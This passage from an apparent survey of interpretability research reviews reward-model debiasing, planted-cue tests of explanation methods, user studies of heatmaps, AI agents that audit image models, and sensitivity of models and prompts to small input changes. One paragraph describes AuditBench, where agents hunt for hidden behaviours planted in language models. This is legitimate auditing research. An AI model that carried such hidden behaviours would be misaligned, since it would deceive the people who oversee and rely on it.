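Some loss on easy pairs is expected, because formatting had helped the models there. The edit narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs from 42 points to 30, which left much of the preference for style in place. The edit could also remove too much. When Sun and colleagues took the ten features from one reward model and switched them off in another, called Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy ones.

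The study's evidence that autoencoders are necessary is a weak comparison, shown in the last row of the table. The method in that row subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain answers from every answer, including those with no formatting to remove. A fairer test would remove only each answer's component along the direction of that difference, as CAFT does. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives some independent support for autoencoders. It reports that their features are much better than raw activations at distinguishing ordinary answers from ones altered to reverse a reward model's preference.

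A length penalty requires no access to the model's internals. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared one with their own method, which finds neurons that correlate with length, bold text and three other cues and sets them to their median values. On RM-Bench, subtracting 0.001 points per character raised one reward model's accuracy from 71.3% to 73.0%, while editing neurons left it at 71.2%. The researchers also trained language models on the preferences of each version of the reward models and compared the language models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Editing neurons gave more wins than the length penalty in all four combinations of reward model and language model. But the judge may favour long answers, and the length penalty did better in all four when the win rate was adjusted for length.

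Both editing methods need someone to name the cue first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead searches for cues by altering answers and seeing how the reward model's preferences change, without using internal features. It identified six likely biases and used them to build new training pairs. Reward models fine-tuned on these pairs did better on two tests of bias than ones fine-tuned on an equal amount of general preference data, and about as well on a general test. This suggests that knowing the cue made each training pair more useful.

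## Controlled tests of whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut

In many of the successes so far, someone knew or suspected the cue before reading the explanations. A developer who is handed a trained model has a harder task, because the model could rely on any spurious cue or on none. To test whether explanations help in this situation, researchers plant a cue in the training data without telling the reader of the explanations what it is.

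A controlled test has three steps. Researchers first train some models on data where a spurious cue correlates with one class, and others on data without the cue. They then add the cue to test images and check that it changes only the first group's predictions. Finally, they apply the explanation method to both groups and see whether the explanations distinguish them. Without the second step, a heatmap that misses the cue could mean either that the method failed or that the model never used the cue.

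### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues, who defined the spurious score, ran this test on three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development, from infancy to after puberty; grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4; and telling ten breeds of dog apart. The planted cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. It always appeared with the same class, which for the hand X-rays was pre-puberty.

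The researchers trained five models of each kind from different random starting points. They used spurious scores to confirm which models were faulty (above 0.85) and which were normal (below 0.1). They compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as strong.

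Write $S$ for this similarity, $E_{\text{faulty}}$ and $E_{\text{normal}}$ for the heatmaps of the two models, $x$ for an image without the cue and $x+c$ for the same image with it. The three measures are:

- **Known cue:** $S\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x+c),\,g\big)$, where $g$ is an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** $S\big(E_{\text{faulty}}(x),\,E_{\text{normal}}(x)\big)$. A high value is bad, because the faulty model then looks normal to anyone who has only ordinary images.
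- **False alarm:** $S\big(E_{\text{normal}}(x+c),\,E_{\text{faulty}}(x+c)\big)$. A high value is bad, because the normal model then seems to rely on the cue too.

The tests covered the plain gradient, integrated gradients and two other variants. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. On the hand X-rays, the values were:

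| Method | Tag: known cue | Tag: concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known cue | Blur: concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

When a faulty model is given a tagged image, an explanation of its output will probably highlight the tag. The paper reports similar findings for the stripe. But no method scored above 0.35 for the blur on any of the three tasks, even when the image contained the blur. A blurred background covers a large area and has no outline to highlight, and a person who saw a few bright pixels there would be unlikely to think of blur.

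The size of that failure is uncertain, though. An appendix table gives the faulty blur models scores of 0.49 to 0.92 on a measure that the paper doesn't define. The measure's name suggests that it is the same comparison with the ideal heatmap. The two sets of figures roughly agree for the tag. The text treats blur as a failure throughout.

The false alarms are more troubling for everyday use. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal models' heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for a faulty model. The similarity was above 0.4 for every method and task with the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for faulty ones, so its heatmaps matched the ideal slightly better for the models that ignored the tag. A developer who suspected the tag and checked a heatmap would have seen apparent confirmation whether or not the model relied on it.

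Some methods may highlight a tag just because it has sharp edges. Adebayo and colleagues published a relevant check in 2018. It replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and tests whether the heatmap changes. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what those layers had learned. Guided backpropagation belongs to a family of methods that are largely insensitive to the higher layers, yet it had the highest known-cue scores for the tag, so a high score there does not prove that a method reflects the model.

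### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues tested concept activation vectors using two sets of concepts, the planted cues and the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. When they tested for each cue by name, the method detected the tag and the stripe in the faulty models but not the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, as a developer who had never thought of a tag would, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal models. The method did seem less prone to false alarms than heatmaps.

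A method called ACE proposes concepts automatically, so people don't have to name them. It cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When the researchers tried it, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined, and it did not work for the stripe or the blur.

Influence functions did respond to all three cues. When a test image contained the cue, the training images that most influenced a faulty model more often contained it too. But someone must first pick a test image with the cue. A common quality check for these rankings is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. That share rose in the faulty models, presumably because every training image with the cue was in one class. A user who relied on the check would therefore have trusted the faulty model more.

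### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

The similarity scores say little about what a person would conclude, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

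| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been told about the cues did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any of the methods. Among people who had been told, only those using concept activation vectors did, with a median of 2. This may be because the method gives the suspected cue its own score, while people using a heatmap have to judge whether a bright corner matters.

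The table also supports a more favorable reading. Without explanations, people who had not been told about the shortcut gave both models a 4. With heatmaps or concept scores, they still gave the normal model a 4 but gave the faulty one a 3, so these explanations made them more wary of the faulty model. Influential training images lowered both ratings equally, so they did not help people tell the models apart. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) counts this study among those where heatmaps helped. The two readings differ on how much a rating of 3 matters. It may be enough to make a developer investigate further, but it would not stop anyone from putting the model into use.

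### Differences that people cannot see

The cause-for-concern scores seem to conflict with the paper's conclusion that these methods do not reveal an unknown tag. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods gave heatmaps for faulty and normal models with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, and the paper defines a low score as a good sign.

Both can be true because a developer has only one of the two models. A faulty model's heatmaps may look different from those of an otherwise identical clean model, but a developer who had the clean model would use it instead of comparing the two. A difference also wouldn't show which model is faulty. Two normal models that start from different random weights may well produce different heatmaps, and the paper does not report how similar those are, though five models of each kind were available to compare.

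Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the measures used in these tests in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They constructed two sets of heatmaps for simple pictures of hearts and ovals. One set marked the planted stripe perfectly, and the other was pure noise. The perfect set scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure, and the noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images have a similarity close to zero, but that estimate evidently does not hold for every kind of image.

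Their alternative puts a trained classifier in the place of the human reader:

1. Train 100 faulty and 100 clean models for a given cue, each from different starting weights.
2. Use 70 of each to produce explanations, and label every explanation "faulty" or "clean".
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone.
4. Test it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, using new images.

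The score is the classifier's accuracy on the last step, so 50% means that it found no usable information. The idea comes from information theory. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of explanations from clean and faulty models, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers rarely got close enough to this limit for their loss to be a good estimate, so the researchers report accuracy.

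The experiments tested integrated gradients heatmaps on two datasets of computer-generated shapes. The cue was a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. The columns headed "unrelated" cover only images that lacked the cue and did not belong to the class associated with it.

| Cue | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unrelated | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unrelated |
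|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Influential training examples scored between 68% and 89%, and a method that extracts concepts from the network scored between 57% and 74%. On 3dshapes, the classifier could detect from the heatmap of an unrelated picture that a model relied on a square elsewhere. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person to this. They conclude that explanations contain much information about unknown cues, often in a form that people cannot perceive.

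However, the cue was unknown only to an imagined human reader, because the classifier had learned from the labelled explanations of 140 models, half of them trained on that cue. A developer who could produce such a set would already know what to look for and could measure the spurious score directly. Each classifier was also tested only on the cue it had trained on, so the scores do not show that a classifier trained on squares and stripes would recognise a hospital tag. Near-perfect accuracy on unrelated pictures may mean that training on altered images changes a network's heatmaps in a general way, which need not reveal what the cue was.

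### Further tests on X-rays and text

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) used a wider range of methods on a single task, recognising an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added one of three cues to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area at the bottom of the image. The same proportion of positive test images contained the cue. When all positive images contained it, the classifiers reached an AUC of almost 1.

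The study's main measure is the share of the cue's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution scores:

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{|\,\text{cue pixels}\,\cap\,\text{top 10\% of pixels}\,|}{|\,\text{cue pixels}\,|}$$

If a tag covers 500 pixels and 400 of them are in the top tenth, the score is 0.8, while a random heatmap would score about 0.1. The researchers used only images where adding the cue reversed the classifier's answer, so they knew the cue mattered in each one. They also checked that the explanation changed when the cue was added, as it should if the answer changed.

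The two best methods were SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for regions of the image, and Attri-Net, a classifier that draws an attribution map for each disease and classifies the image from those maps. SHAP did very well on the tag, which is small enough to fit inside one region, but had trouble with the long, thin lines. Guided backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the training data had contained the cue, which is consistent with the false alarms on the hand X-rays.

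This result is more encouraging than that of Adebayo and colleagues, but it addresses an easier question. Computing the measure requires knowing which pixels belong to the cue, which appears in every image. The result therefore shows which method to choose for checking a suspected cue. The test had no human participants and does not show that someone would discover the bright lines without already suspecting them.

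In 2021, Bastings and colleagues planted cues for text classifiers and compared how well attribution methods found them. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary of the results, how well a method works depends on the task, the dataset and the kind of cue. No single method can therefore be recommended as the best for text.

More recent work on text tests explanations on cues that the models picked up by themselves. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) examined classifiers of hateful comments, including BERT and the language model Qwen3-4B. For each comment that mentioned a social group, the researchers replaced the group with another and measured how much the classifier's probability changed. With the best explanation methods, the attribution scores of the original words predicted this change. In the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions where words about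 race had the highest gradient scores, swapping the group changed the probability by 5.02 percentage points on average, compared with 0.09 in the other half.

The same scores were unreliable for identifying the fairest of several models. The researchers ranked differently trained versions of BERT, and Qwen3-4B with different instructions, by how much attribution each gave to the sensitive words. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the groups mentioned in some validation comments and measuring the effect, which ranked the Qwen3-4B variants perfectly. Training a model to be less biased can change its attributions as well as its behaviour, so the same score may mean different things in different models. Attributions can therefore identify suspicious predictions within one model, but once someone has listed the sensitive words, swapping them is more reliable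 and uses fewer resources.

### What readers make of explanations

Most of these planted-cue tests are several years old and involve small networks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods. Müller reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images and found that null results and even harm were common. The heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias or a bug in a model.

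*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), one of the stronger studies in that review, repeats the wolf and husky test and adds comparison groups. Participants saw images with a biased model's answers and tried to learn to predict those answers. One group also saw real heatmaps, a second saw none, and a third saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image regardless of the model. According to Müller, real heatmaps helped people predict the biased model's answers. They also helped people learn how a model told similar leaves apart, but not why another model confused similar animals. People predicted the answers worse with the uninformative maps than with no maps, so the benefit of real heatmaps did not come from simply having more to look at.

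Other results show how heatmaps mislead. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes a study in which 50 people looked at heatmaps from networks trained on pictures with captions written on them, and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For photographs of taxis, people raised a false alarm, thinking that one network relied more on the caption when it relied more on the picture. Müller also reports interviews with professional developers, some of whom stopped searching after finding one apparent problem in a handful of images.

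Information that only looks like an explanation can make matters worse. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) gave 83 people a model's predictions to help them judge whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly below the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

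All participants saw each candidate's profile and the model's prediction. One group also saw accuracy statistics, and another saw those plus charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. It also followed 89.3% of the model's errors, compared with 75.3% for the others. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out what the model used.

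Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed how the model worked, so the study is not evidence against attributions. But the charts, though all accurate, still drew attention away from a rule with only two inputs. A developer who adds panels to a dashboard to expose a shortcut could hide it instead.

Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their understanding much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer a follow-up question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its previous answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The questions were not about shortcuts, and self-written explanations differ from attributions, but such overconfidence would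 be dangerous in someone checking a model for a hidden cue.

### AI models as readers and investigators

If explanations contain information that people miss, an AI model might read them better. The most direct attempt is *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), which has a vision-language model grade heatmaps from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the heatmap covers the whole object and nothing else. This rubric would catch a classifier that relies on a watermark in the corner, but it would give full marks to one that recognises an object only by its colour. It would also mark down a sound classifier whenever the attribution method wrongly highlighted something outside the object.

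Language models are also unreliable at judging whether a prediction relied on bias when they see only the text. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to make this judgment for 4,000 predictions about comments mentioning race. It flagged 86, but swapping the racial group changed those predictions less than the ones it didn't flag. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better. It flagged 399 predictions, which changed by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. This is still a far weaker separation than the gradient scores achieved. Neither model saw the attributions, so the test leaves open whether they could interpret them well.

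The AI model can also run experiments instead of reading heatmaps. UNMASK does this for text. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) does it for images with SAIA, an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA receives an image model and a target such as "bench". It looks at the images that the image model scores highest, guesses what the model might rely on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and writes a conclusion. It then generates new images with and without the supposed cue. If the image model's scores do not separate the two sets, SAIA revises its conclusion and tries again, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

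The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted cues of 18 kinds, including colour, background and the age or gender of the person in the picture. They did not give SAIA the cue, so the test is closer to a developer's real position than most heatmap tests are. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better with each round. When a model relied strongly on its planted cue, a language model given the right answer chose SAIA's description over those of three simpler methods in 59 to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie.

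Ten other models each relied on two cues. When a model needed both at once (for example, a bench had to be wooden and on a beach), SAIA found both in 80% of cases. When either cue was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A developer could then fix one shortcut and miss the other. These percentages are rough because there were only five models of each type.

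The planted cues were also easier to find than many real ones. Each test model was an ordinary object detector whose score the researchers lowered whenever a second network failed to find the cue, so every cue had a simple name. The agent might never test for sensor noise or a slight difference in contrast. It did worse when cues ran against common associations, as when an apron detector responded more strongly to men, and Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's learned associations limit the hypotheses it proposes. A newer language model would probably propose better hypotheses and run better experiments.

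SAIA also found cues in widely used models that nobody had planted there. YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians, and the image model CLIP relied on a traditional laboratory setting to recognise scientists. Images that the agent generated support both findings, though an image generator may change other parts of the image when it removes a crossing.

Giving an investigating agent more tools does not always help. *AuditBench* (2026) tests AI agents on language models with planted hidden behaviours. One tool, which has the model continue a text, reliably brought out some of these behaviours when a fixed script ran it many times. An agent that could choose when to use the same tool found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Two other tools lowered the agents' success on one set of models by 5 and 11 percentage points, because the agents followed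 false leads or relied too heavily on the tools' output. This resembles the human studies, in which readers may overlook relevant evidence or be distracted by something else.

All these tests rely on planted cues, which may not resemble the shortcuts that models learn in practice. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that evaluations of explanations have mostly used narrow settings, such as hints planted in a prompt. Its system, CHIVE, starts from real conversations with users, looks for unexpected behaviour by a language model, and edits the prompts to find the cause. This produces thousands of explanations for behaviour that nobody designed, each stated as a claim that further edits can test. But without a planted answer, there is no way to count the causes CHIVE missed.

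## Diagnosing sensitivity to small input changes

A model can classify a photograph correctly but misclassify a copy that people can't tell from the original. Shortcuts are one cause, since a model that relies on faint noise may change its answer when the noise changes. Explanations can help diagnose the problem, but many measure what produced an output, which can differ from what would change it.

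### Contribution and sensitivity

The *contribution* of a part of the input is how much of the output it accounts for, compared with a baseline. The model's *sensitivity* to that part is how much the output would change if the part changed slightly. In the one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues, $F(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$ at $x=2$, the gradient of 0 and the integrated gradients score of 1 are both correct. The value of $x$ produced the output, but moving $x$ to 1.9 or 2.1 would not change the output.

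The opposite case, where the plain gradient is large but integrated gradients are 0, matters more for finding shortcuts. Integrated gradients multiply each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline image. If the baseline is black, every black pixel scores 0, however strongly the model would react if that pixel turned white. Suppose a model relies on a white watermark in the corner to predict class B, and an unmarked photograph is black in that corner. Integrated gradients give the corner a score of 0, but the plain gradient there may be large because brightening those pixels would push the output towards class B.

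### Many tiny changes at once

If each part $x_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the output changes by roughly

$$F(x+\delta)-F(x)\;\approx\;\sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Now suppose that no part may move by more than $\epsilon$. Each term in the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its gradient. Adding up these largest terms gives the worst case:

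$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\;=\;\epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Suppose a linear model classifies images of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A brightness change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, too small for most people to notice. Changing one pixel by that much moves the output by only 0.0001. Changing every pixel by that much, each in the direction that moves the output toward the other class, moves it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. This is enough to change the predicted class of any image whose score is within 1 of the threshold between the classes. A heatmap of the gradient's size is a uniform grey because all the weights are the same size.

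Adding random noise would not reveal the problem either. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically changes by about 0.01, a hundredth of the worst case. A developer who tested the model that way would think it stable. Its outputs might stay stable in use until a new scanner or compression format shifted the pixels in a systematic way that lined up with the weights.

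A model that reads a single pixel with a weight of 1 has a far more alarming heatmap, with one bright dot on an empty background. But under the same limit of 0.01 per pixel, its output can change by at most 0.01. For sensitivity to many small changes, the sum of the absolute gradients is a better guide than the brightest spot in the heatmap.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays about the same over the whole step. In the one-variable example at $x=2$, the estimate is zero for any $\epsilon$, although lowering $x$ by 1.5 would halve the output. A developer can check the estimate by changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient and running the model once more to measure the actual change in output. A longer search may still find pixel changes within $\epsilon$ that affect the output more.

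### Question words that models ignore

Too little sensitivity is also a fault. A model that gives the same answer after a question's meaning changes has not used the question properly. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) used integrated gradients to look for neglected words in three question-answering models, then tested the findings with altered questions.

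The first model answered questions about photographs. The researchers used the same photograph with an empty question as the baseline, so a word's score measured what the word added beyond the photograph. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the model correctly answered "very", but "symmetrical" had a low score. The model still answered "very" when the researchers asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking.

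To see how common this was, they replaced the subjects of questions with nouns that consistently scored low, such as "childhood" and "tweet". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. They also deleted every word except those that most often scored highest. The model kept more than half of its original accuracy with only the word "color" left, but this is less striking given that it kept 44.3% with empty questions.

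The highest-scoring words were mostly generic ones, such as "what", "many" and "how". The researchers used such words to write phrases that add nothing to a question, such as "in not many words", and put these phrases before the original questions. As a control, they did the same with phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me". They repeated the test on a second model, which answers questions about tables, and also tried putting the phrases at the end of its questions.

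| Model | Original accuracy | With phrases of high-scoring words | With control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Questions about tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

The last two columns combine several phrases, so a question counts as right only if the model answers it correctly with every phrase in the set. This makes the comparison uneven for tables, which had four phrases of high-scoring words and only two controls. But two of the four were enough to lower accuracy to 5.6%, so most of the difference remains when the number of phrases is equal. Length might also matter, as the control phrases were shorter on average. On the photographs, though, "in not many words" lowered accuracy to 32.5%, while "answer this for me", also four words, lowered it only to 49.8%. The attributions had evidently identified words that could disrupt the model.

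The table model translates a question into a short series of operations, such as selecting the first row. The attributions linked each operation to the words that triggered it. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered one of the operations, and deleting that word led to a wrong answer. Deleting such function words from all the questions lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. For a question about which nation had won the most gold medals, the model selected the first row, which was right only because the table was sorted by rank. On a set of altered tables from an earlier study, its accuracy was 23%. Sundararajan and colleagues had similarly found that a different model trained on the same questions treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

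The third model answered questions about a paragraph of text. Earlier researchers had tried to fool such models by adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph, and Mudrakarta and colleagues asked whether attributions could predict which of these sentences would work. Of the 1,000 attempts they examined, 508 had succeeded. The success rate was 37% when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 60% otherwise. This is a fairer test of prediction than the phrases were, because the earlier researchers had written the sentences without using attributions. The result is also more modest, since many attempts still went against the prediction.

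Integrated gradients predict sensitivity here even though they measure contribution. One possible reason is that replacing a word can move the model's input a long way, so it is not a small change in the sense of the last section. A score that compares the question with an empty one may suit such edits better than a gradient, which describes the model's behavior only near the original wording.

### Two networks that read diffraction patterns

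In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a case in *Communications Materials* where the shortcut was a faint background signal. In X-ray diffraction, researchers aim X-rays at a material and record how its crystals scatter them. The titanium alloy Ti–6Al–4V contains two crystal structures, the alpha and beta phases, and the task was to estimate their proportions from the recorded pattern. The core features are the Bragg reflections, the parts of the pattern that the crystal structure produces.

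Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes an experiment comparing two networks. One was first trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the other on ImageNet and then on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers fine-tuned both on only 250 experimental patterns, and both were highly accurate in conventional tests.

Robustness tests and attention maps, which highlight the areas of an image that a network weighs most, showed a difference between the two networks. The one trained without simulated patterns relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other focused on the Bragg reflections. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have concluded that the simulated patterns had helped little.

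Background noise might predict the phase proportions because of how such data is collected. *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V*, an earlier study of the alloy, used 3,008 experimental patterns from video sequences recorded during heat treatment. In such sequences, the phases change as the treatment goes on, and the background may change too. If they change together, a network can estimate the proportions from the background. The same correlation would be present in test patterns taken from the same sequence.

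In a simulator, by contrast, the researcher decides what varies. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues, in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks only on simulated patterns of pure alpha or pure beta. Their best mean squared error on mixtures of the two was 0.00094, or a typical error of about three percentage points in the share of beta. A network can therefore learn the relevant signal from simulated patterns, which come with exact labels and require no extra labelling work. This may be why the second network in the 2026 study relied on the reflections after so few experimental patterns. However, the comparison covers only one alloy and two networks, and most tasks don't have a simulator this good.

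### Small changes to prompts

Nobody can change a word by 1%, but a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the output has a gradient with respect to those numbers. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) uses this to decide where to alter a question. If $y^*$ is the first token of the model's answer to the prompt $X$, and $e_i$ is the embedding of the prompt's token $i$, the token's score is

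$$a_i=\big\lVert\nabla_{e_i}\log p(y^*\mid X)\big\rVert_2$$

The method then makes a small change at the highest-scoring tokens. If the answer changes, the question may have been ambiguous. In preliminary experiments, scores based on the model's attention were less reliable than scores that measure the output's sensitivity more directly.

The score identifies a position but not a replacement. For that, one can apply the first-order estimate to the step from one embedding to another. Replacing token $x_i$ with token $t$ should change the model's loss $L$ by about

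$$\Delta L\;\approx\;(e_t-e_{x_i})\cdot\nabla_{e_i}L$$

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses estimates of this kind to list, for each selected position, the 50 vocabulary tokens that should raise the loss most. It compares them with random tokens at the same positions, so any difference in damage comes from the choice of token rather than from the gradient selecting a more vulnerable position.

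In Wang and colleagues' study of hateful comments, attributions predicted changes in a language model's output. But the researchers tested only one kind of edit, which they had chosen in advance, and the output was a simple classification.

Measuring sensitivity directly is harder for language models than for classifiers, because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) therefore defines sensitivity as the change in the distribution of answers, divided by the size of the change to the token. A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of sampled answers that change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses it to test whether models can identify which of three parts of a prompt affects their answer most.

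In one example, a prompt asked a model to calculate how long a puzzle would take, convert the result to another unit, and give a smaller number. All five sampled answers were 1, the correct result, so the model had ignored the instruction to give a smaller number. After the researchers removed the request to convert units, four answers were 60 and one, which followed that instruction, was 30, a flip rate of 100%. An instruction can therefore have no visible effect until another part of the prompt changes, and a test that removes one part at a time from the full prompt will miss that effect.

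Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply the first-order estimate to whole prompts with the same meaning. They compare the model's internal states for two prompts, $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$, and limit the change in the log probability of the correct next token $y$:

$$\big|\Delta\log p(y)\big|\;\lesssim\;\big\lVert\nabla_{\mathbf h}\log p(y\mid\mathbf{h}_0)\big\rVert\cdot\lVert\mathbf{h}_1-\mathbf{h}_0\rVert$$

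This limits the overall length of the change, whereas the pixel example limited each part separately. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the distance between two such prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product of the two still rose. An image network examined for comparison moved images of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

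On general instructions to a model with 4 billion parameters, typing errors shifted the internal states most, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capitals, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to typing errors breaking words into different tokens. Reordering the tokens in a prompt template also had more effect than replacing one of them.

The distance is a rough guide to risk, but it cannot show which rewording will change a particular answer. The formula multiplies two lengths and ignores direction. For example, a gradient of (1, 0) and a difference of (0, 70) give a limit of 70, while the first-order change in the output is 0. A step of length 70 may also be far too long for a first-order estimate to be accurate. Liu and Chu found that models with a higher average limit scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, but only within model families, each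 with two or three members. They also reduced the sensitivity by forcing the internal states of the two prompts to match at a chosen layer. This result is partly guaranteed, because identical states at the last layer would give identical outputs.

Their most practical finding, which does not depend on the formula, is that the template usually explained more of the variation in a model's next-token score than the question did. They tested 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset, and this was true of nine of the 11 models. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently. But a developer who tests a prompt in only one template could easily mistake an effect of the template for a property of the task.

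### Explanations that change while predictions stay the same

Explanations can themselves be sensitive to small changes. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani and colleagues altered images slightly so that the heatmaps changed while the predictions stayed the same. A model that outputs the larger of two inputs, $F=\max(x_1,x_2)$, shows how this can happen. The baseline here is (0, 0):

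| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0.01 and 0 | 0 and 0.01 |
| Shapley values | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.495 and 0.505 |

The output is 1 in both cases, and each input changes by only 0.01. But the gradient and integrated gradients shift all the credit from one input to the other, while the Shapley values hardly change.

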